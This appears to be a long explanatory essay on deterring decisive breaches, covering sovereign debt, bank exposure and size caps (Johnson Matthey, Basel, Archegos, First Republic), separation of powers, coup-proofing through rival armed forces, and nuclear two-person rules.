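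Timothy Kehoe and David Levine built a model of a whole economy on this idea in 1993. Anyone who defaults in their model permanently loses access to financial markets, and the only debts that can exist are ones people would rather repay. Alvarez and Jermann (2000), in *Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default*, express the same condition as a debt limit for each person, set as high as possible without making default worthwhile. People in these models trade to insure one another against bad years. Someone who has a good year is supposed to pay the others, but that is also when defaulting is most tempting. The limits prevent default, but people share less risk than they would like.

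### If the defaulter can save

The threat to cut off the farmer's credit works only if something stops him from using the money he keeps by defaulting. Otherwise, if he defaults on $22,200 in autumn, he can use that money to buy seed the next spring and the spring after that, and never need a lender again.

In *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1989), Bulow and Rogoff prove a general version of this for countries. They assume that a small country borrows from competing foreign lenders who have no legal way to punish a default. After defaulting, the country cannot borrow again, but it can still hold foreign bank accounts and buy insurance abroad if it pays in advance.

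Suppose lenders charge 5% interest and never let the country owe more than $100bn. A country at that ceiling might pay $15bn this year, $5bn of it in interest and $10bn to reduce the debt. It would reduce the debt so that it could borrow again after a bad harvest. But the country could default instead, spend the $5bn, and put the $10bn in a foreign account. If the harvest fails next year, the account holds $10.5bn. If the country had repaid, its debt would have grown from $90bn to $94.5bn with interest, leaving room to borrow only $5.5bn. Defaulting leaves the country $5bn better off in each year, with the same protection against bad harvests.

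This works for any ceiling above zero. Lenders who anticipate it will not lend, so reputation alone cannot support any loan.

Lending to a country becomes possible once creditors can harm it directly, for example by seizing its assets abroad or obstructing its trade. Bulow and Rogoff show that the country can then borrow no more than the present value of those penalties. If creditors could cost it $2bn a year in lost trade forever, the limit at 5% interest would be $40bn, and a perfect repayment record would not raise it. The limit might be lower because debtors can bargain. The historical studies that Bulow and Rogoff cite fit this account fairly well. Countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on how faithfully they had repaid before, though defaulters usually had to settle old debts before getting new loans.

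Some economists thought reputation could do more to deter repudiation. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck describe lenders who forgive a default with a good excuse, such as a collapse in export prices, but stop lending to a country that simply refuses to pay. Countries in their model never repudiate their debts, because a good reputation is worth more to them than the money. Bulow and Rogoff reply that a defaulter could insure itself against the same misfortunes elsewhere, so the reputation argument works only if lenders can observe misfortunes that nobody could write into an insurance contract. The two doubt that many important shocks are like this, since a country can hedge commodity prices on world markets.

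Anonymity causes a related problem in digital lending because borrowers who default can open new accounts. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (2026) derives conditions under which buyers repay loans larger than their collateral because they would lose future credit if they defaulted. This deters default only if a new account cannot quickly regain the old credit limit. One way to ensure that is to keep limits low on new accounts for a period.

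A cap on the gain can therefore deter a breach only if the offender can still be punished afterward. Continuation value, the future benefit an offender forfeits by breaching, counts in the deterrence condition only to the extent that the offender cannot use the proceeds to buy a substitute for it.

### Johnson Matthey Bankers

Bank regulators limit lending to one borrower mainly so that a bank survives if its largest borrower fails, whether through fraud or bad luck. Unlike a position limit, which restricts the trader who might do harm, this limit restricts the potential victim.

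Britain tightened its rules after Johnson Matthey Bankers (JMB) failed in 1984. JMB was the banking arm of an old precious metals company and one of the five institutions that set the London gold price. The Los Angeles Times' *Shock Waves Rock Financial Community* describes how JMB's loans grew from $47m to more than $420m in four years. Many of its new customers were merchants and shipowners whom other banks had turned down, and JMB charged them higher rates. It eventually lent 120% of its capital to two clients, when prudent banks lent no more than 10% to even a safe company.

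The Bank of England supervised banks like JMB largely on trust. It began asking about some of JMB's loans in late 1983 and accepted the managers' assurances. JMB failed to file its accounts in March 1984, and the Bank of England waited until June for the next set. That October it bought JMB for £1, after the parent company had put in another £50m, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The Bank of England feared that JMB's failure would damage the rest of the gold market.

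The following June, the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament that the losses were £248m, against £130m of the bank's own capital, reserves and provisions, and that they came directly from "a number of large, related exposures" (Hansard, 1985). JMB had also misreported its position to its supervisor. He announced that in future no bank should lend more than 25% of its capital to one borrower or a closely related group, "other than in the most exceptional circumstances".

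With that limit, JMB's two largest clients could have cost it at most half its capital instead of all of it. But Sir William Clark, a Conservative MP, objected that four borrowers at the limit could still wipe out a bank. JMB had many other bad borrowers, since its doubtful loans came to two and a half times its net worth. Lawson answered that 25% was a general upper guideline and that supervisors would step in well before a bank reached it. He preferred this flexibility to rigid rules, pointing out that banks in the United States still sometimes failed under rigid rules. His approach asked a lot of supervisors, who had been slow to act on warning signs at JMB.

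### The Basel limit

The international standard uses the same figure. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators write into their own rules, first issued guidance on large exposures in 1991. It published the current version in April 2014, to take effect in January 2019, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* limits a bank's exposure to one borrower or connected group to 25% of its *Tier 1 capital*, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. The limit is 15% when both parties are among the banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system, because the failure of one could bring down another. A bank with $40bn of Tier 1 capital could therefore risk up to $10bn on a manufacturer but, if it belonged to the top group, only $6bn on another member. The bank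 must also report every exposure of 10% or more of its Tier 1 capital, and its twenty largest regardless of size.

The standard goes further than the futures rules in deciding who counts as one party. Common ownership is enough, and a company that holds more than half the votes in another automatically counts as controlling it. Two unrelated firms also count together if the failure of one would probably bring down the other. Examples might include a landlord and a tenant whose rent makes up half the landlord's income, or two firms that depend on the same lender. Banks must look for these links whenever their exposure to one party exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital.

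Banks also have to look inside investment funds for the underlying borrowers. If a bank cannot identify what a fund holds, and its stake is above 0.25% of the bank's own capital, it has to assign the stake to an imaginary borrower called the "unknown client". All such stakes count toward a single 25% limit, so a bank cannot escape the rule by failing to find out whom it is lending to.

The biggest exemption is for governments and central banks. A bank may lend several times its capital to its own government, but it must report the exposure. Loans of less than a day between banks are also exempt, to avoid disrupting payments.

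### Archegos

The Basel limit applies to each bank separately, and nobody adds up what one borrower owes to all its banks. This allowed one investor, Bill Hwang, to cost his banks more than $10bn in March 2021.

Hwang ran Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested his own fortune and so was exempt from most disclosure rules for funds. He bet largely through *total return swaps*, in which a bank buys shares and passes the gains or losses on to a client, who pays a fee and puts up some cash as security, known as margin. The bank legally owned the shares, so Archegos did not have to declare them. US prosecutors said its total positions grew from $10bn in March 2020 to more than $160bn a year later. These were concentrated in a handful of companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS.

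Each bank's risk from Archegos depended on how many of the same shares other banks held for it, which the bank could not see. Suppose a bank holds $20bn of shares for a client who has put up $1.5bn in margin. That is 7.5%, the average margin on Credit Suisse's swaps with Archegos. If the client defaults and the bank can sell the shares at prices 5% lower, the margin covers the $1bn loss. If several banks have to sell the same shares at once and the price falls 25%, the bank loses $5bn and the margin covers less than a third of it.

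ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares on 22 March, and its price roughly halved within the week. Archegos could not meet its margin calls. On 25 March it told its banks that it had $120bn of positions and no more than $10bn of its own money left, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's investigation for Credit Suisse's board. Some banks began selling the next day and lost little. Credit Suisse was slower and lost $5.5bn. Nomura lost about $2.9bn, and Morgan Stanley and UBS each lost a little under $1bn.

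The Basel limit would not have prevented this. For a swap, it counts an estimate of what the bank would lose if the client defaulted, which is usually far less than the value of the shares. Even the actual loss at Credit Suisse was only about a tenth of its Tier 1 capital. In that sense the limit worked, since no bank failed because of Archegos. But it applies to each bank separately and does not cap what a client owes in total, so a client with eight banks could owe each of them the maximum.

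Credit Suisse also had a tighter internal limit, which it did not enforce. Its risk managers had capped potential exposure to Archegos at $20m, but during 2020 their measure of that exposure rose to at least ten times that limit. The bank earned $16m from Archegos that year.

Archegos had also lied to the banks about how concentrated its positions were. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The banks still absorbed their losses, because the firm's money was gone. To limit the client's total, someone would have needed to see all the swaps, as the CFTC now adds up a trader's futures positions across exchanges.

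### The American 10% caps

The United States also limits how large a bank may become relative to the whole industry. This limit matters for deterrence because governments can threaten to close a small bank that takes reckless risks, but closing a very large one could do so much damage that they rescue it instead. The bank's owners know this, so the threat deters them less as the bank grows.

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which allowed banks to expand across state lines, caps a bank's share of the nation's deposits at 10%. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a 10% cap on a firm's share of the liabilities of all financial companies. FSOC (2011), the council of regulators that Congress asked to study the Dodd-Frank cap, says the cap is meant to promote financial stability and counter the perception that some institutions are "too big to fail".

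Nobody seems to have derived the 10% figure from a calculation like the farmer's. Katie Cox, who oversaw bank mergers at the Federal Reserve for more than twenty years, says in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) that Congress did no empirical work to justify it. No bank held even 5% of deposits in 1994, so 10% looked generous.

Both caps apply only to acquisitions. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* forbids a financial company to merge with or take over another if the combined firm would exceed 10% of total liabilities. A bank with 9% of the market therefore cannot buy one with 3%, but it can grow to 12% by opening branches and attracting customers.

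Applying the caps only to mergers makes them easy to enforce. A merger needs official approval anyway, so regulators can check the merged bank's market share and refuse. To cap ordinary growth, they would have to make a bank turn depositors away or sell part of its business, even though its share might have risen only because a competitor shrank. Capping ordinary growth would also punish banks for offering better service. But a bank that reached a 15% share on its own would be just as hard to close as one that got there through mergers, so the caps slow the growth of large banks without setting a maximum size.

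Fortune (2023) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all been above the 10% cap on deposits since 2014. They got there partly by taking over troubled firms in the 2008 financial crisis, when JPMorgan bought Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia. After that, the cap stopped them from buying healthy banks.

### First Republic and the problem of waivers

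The 1994 and 2010 laws both make an exception for the rescue of a failing bank. With the Federal Reserve's written consent, the 2010 law's liabilities cap does not apply if the target is in default or in danger of it, if the government's deposit insurer is assisting the sale, or if the deal would increase the buyer's liabilities only trivially.

JPMorgan used the exception in 2023. On 1 May, regulators seized First Republic, a San Francisco bank with $233bn of assets, and sold most of it to JPMorgan the same morning. It was the second-largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan took on all $92bn of First Republic's deposits and bought about $173bn of loans and $30bn of securities, according to The Washington Times (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells off failed banks, agreed to cover about $13bn of losses on the loans and to provide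 $50bn of financing. JPMorgan expected an immediate gain of $2.6bn.

Euromoney's *First Republic failure shows urgent need for deposit insurance reform* reported that JPMorgan was understood to have outbid two smaller banks, Citizens and PNC, for First Republic. The FDIC generally has to choose the bid that costs its insurance fund least, regardless of the buyer's market share. Enforcing the cap would have cost the fund the difference between JPMorgan's bid and the next best one.

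Officials have understandable reasons to waive a cap in these conditions. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history had happened in under two months, and nobody knew which bank would be next. A quick sale to the strongest buyer would calm depositors by Monday morning. It would also give the largest bank in the country another half a percent or so of US deposits, but whatever harm that did would be spread over many years. Any single waiver looks reasonable, but the same reasoning applies in every crisis, and a bank can grow a long way through takeovers that each look small, much like Schelling's offender who proceeds in steps too small to punish.

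The same thing happens outside the United States. Credit Suisse, weakened by Archegos and other scandals, collapsed in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, its only larger domestic rival, to buy it. The financial regulator cleared the merger in place of the competition authority. The Basel standard states that, in stressed circumstances, supervisors "may have to accept a breach" of its limits on lending between banks. Britain's 25% guideline of 1985 included an exception from the start.

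A cap on the size of banks matters most in a crisis, when a government finds out whether it can afford to let one fail, but that is also when the cap is most expensive to enforce. If banks expect the cap to be waived in a crisis, they can prepare to take advantage of it. The three largest American banks cannot buy healthy competitors, so they have reason to keep cash ready to buy failing ones in the next panic. The effect would be worse with an actor willing to break rules, since it could try to cause the emergency that gets the cap lifted.

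As of April 2026, Congress had not changed the liabilities cap or its exceptions, according to PolicyRisk's annotated copy of the law, *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Firms*. Banking rules in general were loosening that year. In July the House passed a package of banking measures that needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). In September the FDIC proposed new timelines to speed up its merger reviews (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). Faster reviews would make regulators rely more on the caps, because checking a percentage takes less time than judging a merger on its merits.

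A waiver can be temporary. The Basel standard requires banks that exceed the ordinary lending limit to correct the breach rapidly, but the American exceptions do not, and JPMorgan could keep everything it bought. Congress could instead let a bank above the cap buy a failing bank on condition that it sell an equal amount of deposits within, say, three years. The emergency sale could still happen over a weekend. The largest banks would probably bid less for a business they could not keep, so the insurance fund would bear part of the cost.

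## Separation of powers and divided armed forces

Caps on traders and banks depend on a government strong enough to enforce them. When a government breaks its own constitution, no stronger authority can step in, so a successful seizure of power is the clearest example of a decisive breach. Constitution writers have tried to prevent such seizures by dividing authority among people who have reasons to stop one another. Some rulers who fear coups have divided their armed forces for the same purpose.

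### Madison's argument

James Madison explained the reasoning in early 1788 in the *Federalist Papers*, a series of newspaper essays he co-wrote to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. Five of the essays deal mainly with the separation of powers, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*. In No. 47, Madison defines tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, including those of an elected majority.

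Most American states already had constitutions that described what each branch could do. In *Federalist 48*, Madison argues that it is not enough to "trust to these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He cites Virginia and Pennsylvania, where the legislatures had ignored written limits that were still in force and repeatedly taken decisions that belonged to the courts or the executive.

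Madison then considers asking the public to settle disputes between the branches. Thomas Jefferson had suggested that any two of the three branches could call a convention to correct a breach. Madison replies in Federalist No. 49 that the legislature would usually win, since its members are numerous and well known in their districts. No. 50 deals with regular reviews, which Pennsylvania had tried. The state's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the branches had kept to the constitution. Some of its leading members had served in the branches they were reviewing, and the council split into two fixed parties. Madison knew of no case in which its rulings had changed what the legislature did.

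In *Federalist 51*, Madison proposes giving the people who run each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include the president's veto and the legislature's control of money. The motives come from each official's wish to keep the powers of his own office, so Madison writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He adds that no branch should depend on another for its pay, and that the defence has to match the danger. He considers the legislature the most dangerous branch, so he wants to split it into two chambers.

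Giving each branch the means to resist the others limits what one branch can gain by acting alone, and giving it a motive makes resistance more likely. Under the U.S. Constitution, the president commands the army, but only Congress can fund it, for at most two years at a time. A president who turned the army against Congress would have no lawful way to pay the soldiers once the existing funding ran out, though this would not stop a president who could also seize the treasury.

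### When dividing power makes theft worse

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) turns part of Madison's argument into a formal model. Officials in the model want to divert public money to themselves, and voters can punish them only by removing them from office. A simplified example shows why the details of how power is divided matter.

Suppose one official controls $100m of tax revenue a year and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If he takes all of it, he gets $100m and loses his job. If voters let him take r every year, staying in office is worth r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10r. He will stay within the limit only if 10r is at least $100m, so voters have to let him take $10m a year. If they set a stricter limit, he would take everything.

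Now suppose two officials have separate access to the same treasury. Each is allowed to take r, but either one can break the rule and take whatever the other leaves, which is 100 − r. Voters therefore need:

10r ≥ 100 − r

This gives r ≥ 9.1, or about $18.2m a year for the two officials together. Dividing the office nearly doubles the loss, because each official can still empty the treasury alone and voters must now keep two people loyal. In a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996) call this a "common pool" problem and warn that badly designed separation can harm voters.

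The remedy is to require both bodies to agree while keeping their interests opposed. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, adapt the idea into a short sequence:

1. The executive decides how much money officials may take in total.
2. The legislature decides how to divide that total between the two branches.

If the executive sets a total of $20m at the first step, the legislature will award itself all of it at the second. The executive knows this and cannot keep any of the money, so it gains nothing by setting a total above zero. It also dislikes seeing the legislature take money, so it chooses zero, even though both branches are as greedy as before.

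| Arrangement | Yearly loss that voters must accept |
|---|---|
| One official | $10m |
| Two officials, each with separate access | $18.2m |
| Executive sets the total, legislature divides it | $0 |
| The same, but the two branches collude | $10m |

The last row applies if the branches can trust each other. The executive makes the whole $100m available, the legislature hands back half, and together they behave like the single official in the first row. But no court would enforce such a deal, and the legislature moves last, so it could keep everything.

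Conflict of interest therefore makes joint authorization much more effective. Deterring the $500m breach took fifteen parties with equal shares, but it takes only two here, because the first expects no share unless it trusts the second.

There is some evidence that politicians restrain one another in practice. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) studies administrative areas that overlap with several electoral constituencies, so that more than one politician deals with the same local officials. New firms were more likely to appear where politicians shared power, and both firm entry and politicians' private gains from office varied with how closely the politicians could watch each other. The paper explains these results by mutual observation, though it describes part of its evidence for this mechanism as suggestive. Mutual observation is a weaker check than a formal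 veto, so politicians may not need the power to block a rival if they can see and expose what the rival is doing.

### Party loyalty

Madison assumed that an official's ambition would be tied to his office. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, that political parties broke this tie almost as soon as the Constitution took effect. The article was causing controversy months before publication, according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

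A member of Congress needs a party's nomination, money and voters. If the president belongs to the same party, a presidential failure can make that member lose the next election, whereas most members are harmed very little when Congress as an institution loses power. So when one party holds both branches, legislators often have more reason to protect the president than to check him. Levinson and Pildes conclude that the United States alternates between two systems, and that the branches really compete only when different parties control them. One of their remedies is to give the minority party more power to investigate the government.

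In the model, collusion requires trust, and party loyalty provides it, because a legislature that expects to share in the president's future success has a reason to hand back half the money.

Gregory Elinson, another legal scholar, replies that divided government has not done much better. By his account, a Congress controlled by the president's opponents "has yet to yield a sustained defense of legislative prerogatives". Drawing on the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and several major reforms, he argues that disagreement within parties matters more than which party holds which branch.

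Removing a president through impeachment usually requires votes from his own party. The Senate can convict only by a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. In Trump's second trial, in 2021, 57 senators voted to convict, including seven from his own party. If a president's party holds at least 34 seats and stays united, the opposing party can investigate and embarrass him but cannot remove him, whatever he has done.

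Neither account implies that separation is useless under a single party. Judges with life tenure depend less on the party that appointed them, and legislators sometimes defy a president of their own party. But not every branch necessarily adds an independent veto.

### Voters who remove the checks

A branch of government that can block theft can also block reforms. Forteza and Pereyra use this to explain why voters sometimes give a president more power, even if they expect him to abuse it.

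In their model, voters do not know whether a reform is needed, but the president does. Let m be the probability voters assign to its being needed, and let the wrong policy cost them 1 in either direction. If they keep the checks, the legislature blocks the reform and their expected loss is m. If they grant special powers, the reform goes ahead. Their expected loss is then 1 − m, plus C, the cost of whatever the president takes for himself. They grant the powers if:

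1 − m + C < m, or m > (1 + C)/2

If C is 0.4, voters have to be more than 70% sure that the reform is needed. A president who asks for special powers only when they are justified can persuade voters by asking. Voters learn nothing from a request by a president who would ask either way, but they will still agree if they were already more than 70% sure. Some presidents will then get special powers for reforms that weren't needed.

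The paper applies this to Latin America. In 1999, 72% of voters backed a Venezuelan constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Similar votes passed with 64% in favour in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina, who wanted market reforms rather than left-wing ones, changed the membership of their supreme courts and kept strong public support.

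*Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (2023) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Voters were willing to grant special powers even when the checks were extremely effective at preventing theft. They also sometimes voted for special powers to push through an agenda they had earlier declined to support. The proposed explanation is that people at an election know only how likely a reform is to be needed, but by the time they vote on special powers, they know whether it is.

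This resembles the waiver of size caps in a banking crisis. The model may even make special powers look safer than they are, since C stands for a limited amount of theft. If the president can use the powers to cancel the next election, the harm has no such limit. Voters who accept a fixed loss for one reform may then be giving up their ability to refuse the next one.

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues have a different explanation, which Forteza and Pereyra summarize. Checks reduce what politicians can take from office, which makes them cheaper for rich lobbies to bribe. Poor voters may therefore prefer a president who steals but is too expensive to buy. Forteza and Pereyra object that this fits left-wing presidents like Chávez better than Fujimori or Menem, whose reforms the elites wanted anyway. Still, the explanation identifies a drawback of limiting what officials can gain from office, because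 an official with little to lose is easier to corrupt.

### Whether constraints prevent a return to autocracy

*Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (Gibler and Randazzo, 2011) examined courts in 163 countries between 1960 and 2000. It found that established independent courts prevented moves toward authoritarian rule in both democracies and nondemocracies, but new courts did not provide the same protection.

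This is encouraging for countries with old courts, but it is hard to know what the courts themselves contributed, because a court that has been independent for decades has probably had few governments that wanted to destroy it. Some of the relationship could also come from how the coders of a well-known democracy index viewed each country. According to *Legal Institutions and Democratic Survival* (Reenock, Staton and Radean, 2013), the earlier study built its measure of judicial independence partly from one component of that index and then compared it with the rest.

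Reenock and his co-authors instead measured how much people trusted the state to respect property by the share of a country's money that was in banks rather than in cash, because people who expect the government to confiscate deposits keep banknotes at home. The researchers then estimated how long democracies lasted between 1961 and 2000, using two lists of democracies. The main models covered 128 periods of democracy with 39 breakdowns on one list, and 137 with 40 on the other.

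Stronger institutions did much more to prolong democracy in richer countries. At an income of about $1,000 a head in 2000 prices, a one-standard-deviation increase in the trust measure added about 10 years to a democracy's expected life. At $3,000, roughly the level of Poland or Chile in the 1990s, it added nearly 40. Below about $772 on one list and $400 on the other, there was no clear benefit. Nearly 15% of the cases were that poor, including Malawi and Nepal. A separate measure of judicial independence showed a similar pattern.

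The 40-year figure is a projection from about 40 breakdowns, so its exact size deserves little weight. Causation could also run the other way, since people who expect a coup might withdraw their savings. Reenock and colleagues doubt this explains the result, because frightened savers should behave much the same in poor and middle-income countries. Their findings also held when they used the trust measure from earlier years.

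Their explanation for the role of wealth starts with a party that has lost an election and must either accept the result or gamble on a violent takeover. Courts can protect an agreement between the two sides only if there is a compromise that both prefer to fighting, and richer countries have a wider range of such compromises.

In this account, courts make it more likely that a breach is punished in two ways. They distinguish real breaches from reasonable responses to changed circumstances, which the public often finds hard to tell apart. Their rulings also give people a common signal to resist. Someone who would join a protest of a million people might stay at home if he expected to be one of fifty, and a ruling that the government has broken the constitution makes it easier for everyone to expect a large turnout. But judges have no troops, so enforcing a ruling against an attempted coup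 still depends on armed people being willing to resist the coup.

### Rival armed forces

Many rulers have created armed groups outside the army, such as presidential guards, militarized police and militias. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. In a 2020 interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, Erica De Bruin said that these forces report to the government outside the military chain of command and have access to the places coup plotters need to capture.

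De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, tested whether this works. She collected data on who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force, and where it was deployed. The version of the data in her later book covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 documents and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Earlier research had often looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so it could not show whether counterbalancing was the reason they survived. De Bruin also included cases where counterbalancing failed, and she examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which had failed.

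Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. That is a substantial advantage, since nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's review, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

De Bruin considered two explanations. Separate forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because their officers rarely meet. Or members of the second force might resist because they expect a new regime to demote or disband them. The case studies gave much more support to the second. This fear of losing their positions is a military example of Madison's "personal motives". It depends on soldiers having careers to protect, which is one reason why replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems could weaken the mechanism.

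However, rulers who counterbalanced did not face fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. On this evidence, dividing the armed forces limits the damage from coup attempts but does not deter them.

### Why soldiers still attempt coups

A lower chance of success may not put plotters off, partly because a new force also changes what the army can expect if it stays loyal.

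Suppose officers value a successful coup at 100 and a failed one, which leads to prison or death, at 0. Before the ruler creates a new guard, a coup has a 50% chance of success, so its expected value to them is 50. Their current careers are worth 60, so they stay loyal. Then the ruler announces a guard that will take over some of the army's money and influence.

| Situation | Chance of success | Value of attempting | Value of staying loyal | Do they attempt it? |
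|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50% | 50 | 60 | No |
| Guard announced but not ready | 50% | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Guard ready | 30% | 30 | 40 | No |
| Guard ready, army badly neglected | 30% | 30 | 20 | Yes |

The second row describes the dangerous period, when the officers already expect to lose status but the guard cannot yet stop them. Even when the guard is ready, a ruler who neglects the army too much can give the officers a reason to attempt a coup that is unlikely to succeed. In the deterrence condition, the guard reduces the expected gain from a breach but also reduces the continuation value that was keeping the army loyal.

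In Ghana, for example, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard in the 1960s, and army officers resented its better treatment. They overthrew him in 1966 while he was abroad, although the guard fought back. The Strategy Bridge contrasts this with Sierra Leone and Cuba, whose rulers relied on paramilitary police and survived. Across all the countries in the data, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect, so Ghana's experience may not be typical of guards.

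De Bruin acknowledges that rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, so the force and the coup attempt may both result from the same threat. Counterbalancing might then deter some attempts without this showing up in the data. The case studies make resentment a plausible cause of the increase in attempts, but they cannot show how much of it resentment explains.

Rulers may be able to choose a safer moment to divide their forces. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators do this despite the risk of retaliation, starting from recent research suggesting that timing is essential. The period after a failed coup is an obvious candidate because many of the likely plotters are dead, in prison or out of the army. This fits the example above, where the second row is dangerous only if the army still has a good chance of success.

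The second force can also attempt a coup itself. In September 2015 Burkina Faso's presidential guard, which the government had been considering disbanding, took the interim president hostage and announced that it had taken power. The regular army acted as the counterweight to the guard. Its units marched on the capital, and the president was back in office within about a week.

### The cost of two armies

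Counterbalancing has drawbacks even when no coup takes place. De Bruin points to work by Caitlin Talmadge and Sheena Chestnut Greitens showing that measures to prevent coups can make armies worse at fighting wars and give security forces incentives to repress civilians.

The largest risk of dividing the armed forces is civil war. Coup attempts do not usually cause one, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to escalate when there is an armed counterweight. A coup that the whole army joins or opposes may be over in hours, but if two forces with their own weapons and commanders take different sides, neither may be able to win quickly. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

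Sudan is a severe example of this. President Omar al-Bashir had himself taken power in a coup in 1989. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in Darfur, under the command of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The RSF became a counterweight to the army and later reported directly to Bashir. It also earned its own income from gold and from sending fighters to the war in Yemen, so Bashir was less able to control it through its budget.

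The RSF's leaders joined the army's generals in removing Bashir during mass protests in April 2019, instead of protecting him. In October 2021 the two forces carried out another coup, against the civilians they had been sharing power with. Two rival forces can block each other only while their interests conflict, and both times the army and the RSF shared an interest in removing someone else.

Their rivalry became violent when politicians tried to end the division. A deal in December 2022 was supposed to restore civilian government and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. They began fighting in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and by 2025 the war had driven more than 12 million people from their homes.

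The merger was dangerous for the same reason that counterbalancing can stop a coup. The RSF's commanders owed their wealth and influence to leading a separate force. After a merger, they would have had to trust rivals who no longer needed to bargain with them. The army could expect the RSF to grow stronger during a ten-year delay. Nobody in Sudan was strong enough to guarantee either side's safety, so each had a reason to fight before the other gained an advantage.

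## Joint authorization for nuclear weapons, digital treasuries and AI model weights

Sudan's army and its paramilitary rival could each start a war without the other's approval. Joint authorization removes the ability to act alone. The United States uses it to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and companies use it to protect digital money and AI models.

### The two-person rule and coded locks

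The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security for American nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, at least two people must be present who have passed a reliability screening, understand the task and can recognize an incorrect or unauthorized action. A guard who knew nothing about warheads would not count as the second person, because he could watch a colleague sabotage one without realizing it.

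Coded locks require authorization from someone in another location. A *permissive action link* stops a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Missile crews also need a launch code from outside, so a crew could not start a war with its own keys alone. Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons* that submarine crews, by contrast, kept some technical ability to launch without contact with the national command until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded devices on their missiles.

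The launch procedure also has to work if some officers refuse. Land-based missiles are organized in squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. After checking the order, the two officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough to launch all 50 missiles, even if the other three crews refuse.

Requiring all five crews to agree would have made a wrongful launch harder, but it would also have let any one crew block a lawful order. Nuclear planners call this the "always/never" problem, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise.

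### Why the president's authority lies outside these controls

Officers use these controls to verify that a nuclear launch order came from the president, but nobody else has to agree to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president carries a card with a code that proves his identity, and once the Pentagon has confirmed it, neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

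The main reason for this arrangement is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in half that. After allowing for detection and launch, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second person had to agree but could not be reached, the country might be unable to respond.

In the 1950s the same worry led President Eisenhower to give some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time to contact him. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in 1961 that a subordinate commander "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. As communications and warning systems improved, presidents withdrew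 these permissions, and the last one seems to have ended in 1992.

Officials have occasionally tried to add a second approver informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the most senior military officer, asked to be called about any such order. Knight-Boyle notes that officers were not obliged to follow either instruction. Milley later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

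Some former officials think the present system is safer than it looks. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an unexpected order would prompt senior officers to ask questions and bring in advisers. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, agreed, but saw little protection against a president who was "erratic in a war", when a strike is much easier to defend as lawful. The crews who turn the keys cannot guard against this, because they don't know why the president gave the order.

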